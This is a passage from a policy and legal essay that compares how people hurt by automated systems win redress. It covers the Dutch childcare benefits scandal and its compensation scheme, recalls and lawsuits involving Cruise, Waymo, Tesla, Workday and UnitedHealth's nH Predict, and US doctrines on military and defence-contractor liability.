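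Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the remaining €2,000 but can document only €1,500. If the tax office reduced her benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have to repay about €417, but under the all-or-nothing rule she would have to repay the full €10,000.

The Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, even after its consequences were known. Unlike Robodebt's victims, who often won their individual appeals, Dutch parents who challenged the rule usually lost. The court reversed its position in October 2019, although the statute had not changed, and apologised to parents in 2021.

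Officials made matters worse by treating small errors as fraud. After the press reported in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to claim benefits, the tax office became more aggressive. It set up a team to pursue childcare agencies that it thought were helping parents cheat. In 2014, it stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, without establishing that each had done anything wrong. Staff also labelled many parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which denied them an affordable repayment plan.

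The risk model was trained on past applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. It then scored new applications, and employees checked the highest-scoring ones by hand without knowing why the scores were high. A parent whom the model wrongly flagged could lose a year's benefit and be labelled a fraudster, whereas with a proportionate law and fair-minded officials she would only have lost some time finding receipts.

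Removing the model would not have prevented the scandal. The tax office was already reclaiming whole years of benefit before 2013, and staff, not the model, selected the Eindhoven parents. The model mainly affected whom the office scrutinised, which is why its use of nationality mattered.

### What the data protection authority found

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the tax office had broken the law in three ways. It had kept data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens long after it should have deleted them, and in May 2018 still held such data on about 1.4 million people. It had used Dutch citizenship as an indicator in the risk model until October 2018. Staff had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In one case, staff who suspected some Ghanaian applicants pulled up the records of every applicant with Ghanaian nationality.

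The authority considered the second and third practices discriminatory. The tax office had a reason to check that foreign applicants were living in the country lawfully, because the benefit depended on it. But it could have checked their residence status instead of treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

The model's citizenship indicator recorded whether an applicant was Dutch, not whether she had a second nationality. The tax office separately admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra checks because of their dual nationality. Removing the citizenship indicator may not have made the model fair, since a model can pick out migrants through characteristics more common among them, such as low income.

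### Journalists, two MPs and a missing memo

In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of the Eindhoven parents and recommended compensation, but the tax office did not pay. From September 2018, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on the affair, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pressed ministers for documents. Omtzigt's questions embarrassed his own governing party. The Dutch parliament's inquiry began while the responsible cabinet was still in office, unlike the royal commission on Robodebt.

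Ministers often refused to release internal papers, saying they had to protect officials' "personal policy views". In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that the office had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. Parents who asked for their own files sometimes received many pages of blacked-out text.

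A parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The cabinet then promised to publish more of the internal advice behind its decisions, and the government later set up a public register of algorithms.

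Individual parents have found it harder to learn what happened to them. According to government answers in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a parent can ask whether officials labelled her as having acted with intent or gross negligence. If the first search finds nothing, she can request another, but she has to supply information that helps staff know where to look. In November 2026, almost six years after *Ongekend onrecht*, the Council of State ordered the benefits agency to provide more information in lawsuits by parents whom it has refused a payment and who suspect they had this label, according to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026).

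### A resignation, two fines and no prosecution

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021. Few governments have fallen because of how an agency treated benefit claimants. But an election was already due two months later, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party came first in the election, and he remained prime minister until 2024. Some politicians did step down, including Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister of social affairs, who gave up the leadership of the Labour Party the day before the cabinet fell.

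The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data. In April 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist that covered more than 270,000 people, many of whom had nothing to do with childcare benefits. Formally, the minister of finance had to pay both fines, but the money went to the treasury, which the same minister runs, so the state as a whole lost nothing. Together, the fines came to less than 0.1% of what the government had spent on repairing the scandal's damage by the end of 2025. They mattered mostly because they came with formal findings that the tax office had broken the law, which were harder for officials to dispute than newspaper reports.

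The ministry of finance reported the tax office to prosecutors in May 2020 for possible discrimination and extortion, which in Dutch law includes an official knowingly demanding money that is not owed. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to investigate. They saw no evidence that officials had knowingly demanded money that parents did not owe, and they could not charge the tax office because it is part of the state.

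This immunity comes from a 1994 case about aviation fuel that leaked into the soil at the Volkel military airbase. The Dutch Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot charge the state with a crime, because ministers answer to parliament for its conduct. Municipalities and provinces have a narrower immunity, for tasks that the law reserves to government. The immunity can also protect officials who carried out the state's policy. In 2015, the Senate rejected a bill to abolish it. Ministers can face trial for crimes committed in office, but only if the government or the lower house orders the prosecution.

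Dutch companies have no such immunity. If a bank had selected customers for fraud checks by nationality, prosecutors could have charged it with discrimination, though they might not have won. Immunity distinguishes public from private deployment more clearly than the size of the fines does, because it depends entirely on who ran the system.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, covering two decades of policy on benefit fraud, reported in February 2024. It found that the cabinet and parliament had failed, agencies had acted illegally and the legal system had fallen short. According to Dutch News, it also criticised journalists for creating hype about fraud and warned that a similar scandal could happen at any moment. The inquiry recommended raising the data protection authority's budget to €100 million. It could not punish anyone, and because it blamed so many institutions, its report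 gave no obvious reason to dismiss any particular official.

### At least €30,000 for each victim

*Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026) sets out how the government calculates compensation. A parent recognised as a victim gets back the benefit she wrongly lost, plus 25% of that amount for financial harm. For distress, she receives €500 for each half-year between the first bad news from the tax office and the decision on her case. If the total is below €30,000, the government tops it up to that amount.

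A parent who wrongly lost €12,000 and waited eight years would be due that amount, plus €3,000 for financial harm and €8,000 for distress, a total of €23,000 before interest. A €7,000 top-up would bring her to the €30,000 minimum. In principle, the distress payments make delay cost the state €1,000 more per year, but another year would not change this parent's payment, because her compensation before the top-up would still be below the minimum. About 60% of recognised victims received no more than €30,000.

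| Position at the end of 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Applicants | 69,577 |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 |
| Average basic award | about €40,400 |
| Basic compensation paid | more than €1.7 billion |
| Total spending on the recovery operation | about €6.9 billion |
| Total budget, including later years | €11.3 billion |

The average basic award is several times what a typical Robodebt victim can expect, but basic awards account for only about a quarter of the spending. The government has also paid off parents' debts, compensated their children and former partners, funded municipal support and employed a large organisation to run it all. The full budget works out at about €258,000 per recognised victim. By October 2026, the budget was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

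Some parents lost more than the formula covers, for example because they lost a home or fell ill because of their debts. They can apply for the rest through a foundation that Princess Laurentien helped start, a government service called MijnHerstel ("my recovery") or an official committee on actual losses. Since September 2026, they can also ask for a precise calculation of their own losses instead of standard amounts.

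### Late decisions

The government aims to offer every parent entitled to this extra compensation a final settlement by the end of 2027, but it is unlikely to succeed. The foundation was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and would need to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Slow handling of objections to the basic awards is also holding up the work, as Palmen told parliament in a letter published in 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

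At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were waiting for a decision. The law normally allows up to 18 weeks to decide an objection that goes to the advisory committee, but the committee alone was taking an average of 21 weeks. By then, judges had set the agency 17,937 deadlines after parents went to court over late decisions. The agency missed 14,083 of those deadlines, according to the Tweede Kamer.

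Judges usually order the agency to pay the parent a penalty if it misses such a deadline. In June 2026, the Council of State suspended the penalties for late decisions on parents' actual losses. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports that at least two district courts kept imposing them. The Council confirmed its ruling on 2 December, according to Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). The agency will owe no penalties for these delays until at least 3 June 2027, but it still has to pay €100 a day, up to €15,000, if it is late in deciding objections. About 16,000 parents were waiting for a first decision on their actual losses.

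The Council reasoned that a penalty should push the government to decide faster, and that this one certainly would not and could even be counterproductive. The agency had a huge backlog and legal deadlines that the Council itself called unrealistic, so it could not have decided much faster however much it cared about the money. This differs from the problem Levinson raised, that officials may not care enough about such payments. The Council conceded that suspending the penalties was hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection.

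The Dutch scheme paid quickly when it did not have to measure each parent's losses. Many parents received €30,000 in 2021, within months of the government's promise. Parents with larger losses may wait until 2028, about as long as Robodebt victims who want an individual assessment.

### Payments to people who may not have been victims

The government first expected several thousand victims, not 44,000. In June 2026, the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the people the government had compensated were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If that is right, compensating them cost at least €600 million.

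The dispute is about letters that the tax office was supposed to send parents, asking for evidence, before it stopped or reclaimed their benefit. In 2020, the government decided to treat parents who had never received such a letter as victims, because they had had no chance to defend themselves. Officials assumed that the tax office's records of these letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had not received one. But a fairly complete record existed. Government auditors examined it and considered the information correct and complete, according to a February letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026).

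*NRC*'s figure comes from seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme and from internal emails and memos, not from a review of the files. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure but replied that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every case. In answers to parliament in July, State Secretary Eerenberg (2026) added that the record shows only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent responded. Some parents may have replied and lost their benefit anyway, and others may qualify as victims for a different reason. About 34,000 parents received compensation at least partly because the tax office had shown bias, but Eerenberg could not tell how many of those cases depended on missing letters.

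These are good reasons to doubt the exact number, but they do not explain why the government ignored the record for so long. According to *NRC*'s sources, officials had warned about this from the beginning, and politicians blocked the record's use because they feared looking heartless towards parents again. Eerenberg acknowledged earlier warnings that the policy was too generous, but said the first concrete evidence of a reliable record arrived in the summer of 2024. The government will not reclaim the money or reassess old cases, because it considers this impractical and likely to cause great distress. It now checks the record for new applications and in appeals.

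This is the opposite of the resistance to paying damages that Rosenthal described. After such a famous scandal, Dutch politicians apparently feared refusing a real victim more than paying someone who wasn't a victim. A bank compensating its customers would have more reason to check who was entitled, because its shareholders would pay for each mistake.

The scheme's quick first check also failed to recognise about 14,740 parents whom a fuller review later accepted as victims, roughly a third of the total. These parents waited longer, and another 92 were recognised only after they objected to the fuller review. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), *NRC* found that wrongly accepted applications had also delayed help for real victims.

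Generous payments probably attracted some unfounded applications. Too few eligible people claimed the much smaller Robodebt payments, but with €30,000 available, more than a third of Dutch applicants did not qualify, even under lenient rules. A scheme that demands little proof will miss fewer victims but pay more people who are not victims, and a government can reasonably prefer that. Dutch ministers went further by not using evidence the state already had.

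### What court claims reveal about fault

Parents can receive both compensation and an explanation without a lawsuit. A caseworker goes through the parent's history with her, explains in writing what happened in each year, and apologises on the government's behalf if she is a victim. Few settlements offer anything comparable. The number of recognised victims is a poor measure of how many people the tax office wronged, because it depends on what Eerenberg called a political choice about which grounds should count. The formula also treats parents the same whether the model or officials selected them, so the awards do not show how much of the harm came from the model.

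Parents can still sue, and in 2023 two district courts held the state liable to some who did. According to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government did not appeal the Overijssel judgment because it did not want to face victims in court, but it reserved the right to defend later cases. In other answers that year, it argued that lawsuits were unnecessary because its own scheme could cover all of a parent's losses. It did not want to use individual cases to prove that the tax office had behaved properly (Tweede Kamer).

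That changed in February 2026, when the state began using the record of letters as evidence. By the end of June it had done so in eight civil cases. In the only one to have reached judgment, the children of a recognised victim had sued for damages. Their family had already received €718,250 from the scheme, including €430,250 for the mother. The court found that the tax office had sent its letters and had not acted unlawfully. Eerenberg pointed out that the court had not decided whether the mother deserved her status as a victim, which is a matter for the administrative courts. Even so, the state had paid the family for unfair treatment and then persuaded a judge that nobody had proved it acted unlawfully. The family could still appeal.

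A court in The Hague reached the opposite result on 25 November 2026, in a case brought by three other children. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the tax office had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother over eight years, and that she lost her home twice. The scheme paid her almost €200,000, all of which went towards her debts. Two of the children received €8,000 each and the third €6,000, based on their ages and not on what had happened to them.

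The state had accepted liability towards the mother but argued that it owed the children nothing more. The court agreed that the benefit rules protect parents, not children, but found that the state had broken a separate duty of care, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains. The tax office had deducted old debts from new benefits year after year and could have foreseen that this would push the family into severe hardship. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, it should have considered the children's interests.

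The court explained what the state did wrong far more precisely than a standard payment would show, but its judgment applies to three people. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that other victims' children could not automatically rely on it. The court has not yet set damages, partly because other problems in the family may have contributed to the harm, and it urged the two sides to settle.

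## Failures of commercially sold AI

In the United States, a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a car's software must tell a federal regulator and fix every affected vehicle. No comparable federal duty applies to a company whose software wrongly rejects job applicants or cuts off patients' care. Such decision software resembles systems like Robodebt more closely than driving systems do, but driving systems show how much a recall law can achieve.

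### The duty to recall vehicles and report crashes

Under a federal law dating from 1966, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and inform the vehicles' owners. It must also repair the defect for free, as *Safety Recall NHTSA · 26E026000* (2026) explains. The defect only has to create an unreasonable risk, so the duty can apply before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, though most manufacturers agree first. A recall may be a software update. NHTSA's letter to the driverless-taxi company Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), confirms that the regulator publishes the details.

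Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In 2023, they had to report within one calendar day of learning of a crash, according to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). The regulator can therefore learn of these crashes without waiting for a victim to complain.

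### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car (Local News Matters, 2024). The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet.

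A human driver had caused the first impact, so the dragging was the clearest sign of a fault in Cruise's software. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

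A year later, in September 2024, NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million and required regular reports and quarterly meetings (Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The deal was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors cited Cruise's internal investigation and its offer to cooperate (Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*). Admati and colleagues warned that this kind of leniency makes misconduct cheaper.

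General Motors had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, so $2 million in fines was a weak deterrent. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could not run its main business without them. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior staff in December. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason. A benefits agency faces no comparable penalty, because no regulator can revoke its authority to pay benefits.

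Press reports in May 2024 put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. The company did not publish the terms.

### Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has made several recalls without a disaster to prompt them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a dated account of one that covered 3,871 vehicles:

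- On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
- On 8 June, the company's safety board decided on a recall.
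- Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June.

Waymo fixed every car within six weeks of the Bay Area incidents, while the Australian government took more than four years to stop Robodebt. Owning all the cars helped Waymo, because it could change the whole fleet itself without contacting customers. But the Department of Human Services also controlled its own system and could have stopped it just as quickly.

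Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 but did not decide on a recall until 2 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Because the software had already been updated, the recall changed little in the cars, but it put the fault on the public record. Waymo called the recall voluntary and said its cars had far fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. By then, NHTSA was already demanding details of the incidents (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

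The threshold for a recall can be low. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. That day, Waymo restricted driving in similar conditions, and four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

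### The verdict against Tesla

Recalls take longer when the manufacturer disputes that its product is defective. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the driver was entirely to blame.

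In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down the award: $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that it did not have some of the crash data, but during the lawsuit an expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Gilles expected damages claims to produce this kind of disclosure.

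The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the total award to about $170 million. Business groups also filed a brief supporting Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer.

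### Workday and its customers' hiring decisions

Workday sells personnel software that many large employers use to screen job applicants. In 2023 Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers using the software rejected him, sued Workday rather than those employers. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

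Anti-discrimination law mainly binds employers, so Workday argued that it was the wrong defendant. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She reasoned that the law could treat Workday as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it a traditional part of their job, rejecting candidates. In May 2025, she let applicants over 40 from across the country join the age discrimination claim. She later ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features, which applicants could not easily have found out themselves.

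On 22 June 2026, Lin also allowed most of the newer claims to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even when the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

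Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone, although Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes the case as one in which a company "was held liable". The company has not announced any payment to applicants or any withdrawal of its screening tools.

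If the plaintiffs win, a court could order Workday to change the product for all its customers. That would resemble a recall, but it would come only after years of litigation.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit over nH Predict is the closest private parallel to the welfare cases because it concerns a large organisation that allegedly used a prediction to cut off payments. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, sells plans under Medicare Advantage, a privately run version of public health insurance for older people. The federal government pays most of the cost of these plans but did not commission the software, so the deployment is private with some state involvement.

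The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought for about $2.5 billion. It predicts how many days of care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

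Journalists at STAT, a medical news outlet, exposed the tool in 2023. They obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. The families sued that November. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) notes that UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and that people made every coverage decision. Staff who risked discipline for departing from the prediction would have had little freedom to overrule it, so the dispute will depend partly on how strictly managers enforced the target.

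The evidence does not establish the 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody checked. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%. A US Senate investigation provided more general evidence, finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

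Most of the families' claims failed early because federal Medicare law overrides many state-law claims. The two that survived were contract claims based on UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Government involvement therefore reduced the insurer's liability, though federal law also blocks many state-law claims over private employers' health plans.

The lawsuit has made UnitedHealth disclose a great deal to its opponents. The court refused the company's request to start with evidence about the named plaintiffs only. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires documents dating back to 2017 on how the tool works, why UnitedHealth adopted it, what savings it expected and what its internal AI review board thought. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules.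 Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (2026) reports that the company had until 29 April to produce tens of thousands of documents. Parties do not normally publish such documents, so the public may learn what they contain only if someone uses them in court.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027 for the case against UnitedHealth, more than five years after the company stopped paying for Lokken's care. In September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose later deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026)). The defence relies on a rule that can stop customers from challenging prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It could matter because the families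 want damages for overpaid premiums or, alternatively, for breach of contract (Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026)).

UnitedHealth has paid no damages in the case. It renamed naviHealth in 2024 (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*), but its evidence to the court in early 2026 implied that it was still using nH Predict. NaviHealth also served Humana, another large insurer, which faces its own class action.

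### Arbitration and confidential settlements

Private failures often come to light in the same ways as public ones. STAT's reporting on nH Predict played much the same role as reporting by *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws did in the Dutch scandal, and lawsuits later produced more documents. But companies can keep failures quiet in some ways that agencies mostly cannot.

Many companies' contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually one at a time. In 2023, a federal judge sent four Tesla owners to arbitration over complaints about how Tesla had advertised its driving systems, because they had accepted such a clause when ordering their cars. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had no contract with Tesla, so they could bring their claims before a jury. UnitedHealth also uses arbitration. In March 2026, a court sent three of the five named plaintiffs in an unrelated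 antitrust case to arbitration, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendant UnitedHealth's Answer* (2026). Benefit claimants usually have no such contract, so they are much less likely to face this obstacle.

Confidential settlements hide the outcome even when the lawsuit is public. In April 2024, just before the trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a crash with Autopilot on, and asked the court to keep the amount secret. Public bodies can also settle quietly, as Rosenthal pointed out, but auditors and people who file freedom-of-information requests can sometimes trace the money. Class action settlements are harder to hide in either sector because a judge has to approve them in open court.

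Therefore, a smaller share of private failures than of public ones has probably been documented. If so, counting well-known scandals exaggerates how often states fail compared with companies.

### Product and payer

The commercial cases differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the public ones.

| | Compensation | Disclosure | Withdrawal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Reported settlement of $8–12 million | False report, later corrected through investigations | Service stopped within four weeks; 950 cars recalled | $2 million in federal fines; permits suspended |
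| Waymo construction zones | None reported | Public recall report with dates | 3,871 cars restricted, then updated within six weeks | None reported |
| Tesla crash | $42.6 million, under appeal | Crash data recovered for the lawsuit | About two million cars recalled four years later | $200 million in punitive damages, under appeal |
| Workday | None reported | Customer information for the plaintiffs | None reported | None reported |
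| nH Predict | None from the lawsuit | Internal documents for the plaintiffs | None reported | None reported |

Companies stopped or restricted dangerous driving systems within weeks in two of the three vehicle cases. Decision software has stayed in use for years in both sectors: more than four years at Human Services, nearly two at Michigan's unemployment agency with MiDAS, and apparently more than six at UnitedHealth. Five cases cannot prove a pattern, but who paid for the software does not easily explain this difference.

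The recall law is a likely explanation. It applies to manufacturers regardless of who their customers are, so an ordinary car in a city's fleet gets the same repair as a family's. No US federal law requires a supplier of hiring or benefits software to fix a fault for all its users, whether they are companies or public agencies. The EU AI Act's recall rules should narrow this gap in Europe once they apply to high-risk decision software. NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving automated driving, but Hilbert's statement that no system yet tracks AI harms describes decision software well.

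Part of the difference in accountability between cars and decision software would exist even without recall laws. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while a rejected applicant may never know that software was involved. People can also claim larger damages for injuries than for lost benefits or rejected job applications. A recall law for decision software would still need a way to discover faults that victims cannot see.

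Whether a public or private body runs the system matters more when victims seek money. If a federal agency had been the defendant in the Tesla case, the Federal Tort Claims Act would have ruled out the $200 million in punitive damages. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2000, individuals generally cannot sue a state for damages under the federal age discrimination law. A 50-year-old whom Workday's hiring software wrongly screened out could therefore seek damages under that law from a private university but not from a state one. If Lin's reasoning holds, the applicant could sue Workday in either case.

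## Defence procurement

A bystander hurt by a Tesla can sue the manufacturer. A soldier hit on duty by a US Army vehicle running the same software cannot sue the Army, and his claim against the supplier may depend on what the Army told the supplier to build. The EU AI Act would do little to help a European soldier, because it exempts purely military systems.

### Injured soldiers and the government

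The US Supreme Court decided three soldiers' cases together in *Feres v. United States* (1950). One man had died in a barracks fire and another after Army surgery, and Army surgeons had left a towel in the abdomen of the third. The Federal Tort Claims Act has no general exception for soldiers, but the Court created one for injuries "incident to service". It reasoned that soldiers already receive benefits without proving fault, and that their rights should not vary with the state where they are stationed. In later decisions, the Court added that lawsuits would undermine discipline.

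Courts read "incident to service" broadly. In 1987, the Supreme Court rejected a constitutional claim by James Stanley, a sergeant to whom the Army had secretly given LSD in an experiment. A soldier run over in a test of a driverless truck would therefore almost certainly have no claim for damages against the government, even if his commanders knew the software was faulty. He would still receive medical care and disability benefits. In 2019, Congress allowed service members to claim for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Defense Department decides those claims itself.

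The British army has functioned without a rule like *Feres* since Parliament ended one in 1987, although "combat immunity" still protects decisions made in battle. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court let the family of Stephen Allbutt, whom another British tank crew had killed by mistake in Iraq, take their claim to trial. The family argued that the Ministry of Defence should have supplied better equipment for identifying targets. A claim about a faulty targeting model could be quite similar.

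### Combatant activities

The Tort Claims Act contains an exception for "combatant activities" in wartime, which protects the US government against claims by civilians as well as soldiers. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship used Aegis, a highly automated air-defence system. Relatives sued the government and the companies that had built Aegis, and a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992 under the exception.

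The Navy's own investigation found that Aegis had worked correctly and that the crew had misread its data under stress, so the suppliers might have won at trial. But because the case against them was dismissed, no court examined whether the way Aegis displayed information had contributed to the crew's mistake. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, about $249,000 each, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

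### Boyle and the supplier's defence

The *Feres* doctrine does not protect suppliers. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outwards, as the military had specified. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) notes that his estate could not sue the government or the officials who had approved the design, so his father sued the manufacturer. A jury found in the family's favour.

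In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices agreed that federal law can override such a claim. Choosing a hatch is the kind of policy decision for which nobody can sue the government. If people could sue the supplier instead, the government would pay indirectly, through higher prices. The defence applies when three conditions are met:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
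- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not

The third condition removes a supplier's incentive to keep quiet about risks. All three apply whether the victim is a soldier or a civilian. The Court declined to base the defence on *Feres*, partly because that would have stopped soldiers from suing even over features the government never asked for.

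The Court gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires, so an injured person can sue over the missing feature. The defence also generally does not cover a stock product that the government orders from a catalogue. A supplier that sells an army the same AI model it sells everyone else would therefore have little protection.

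### Hencely v. Fluor

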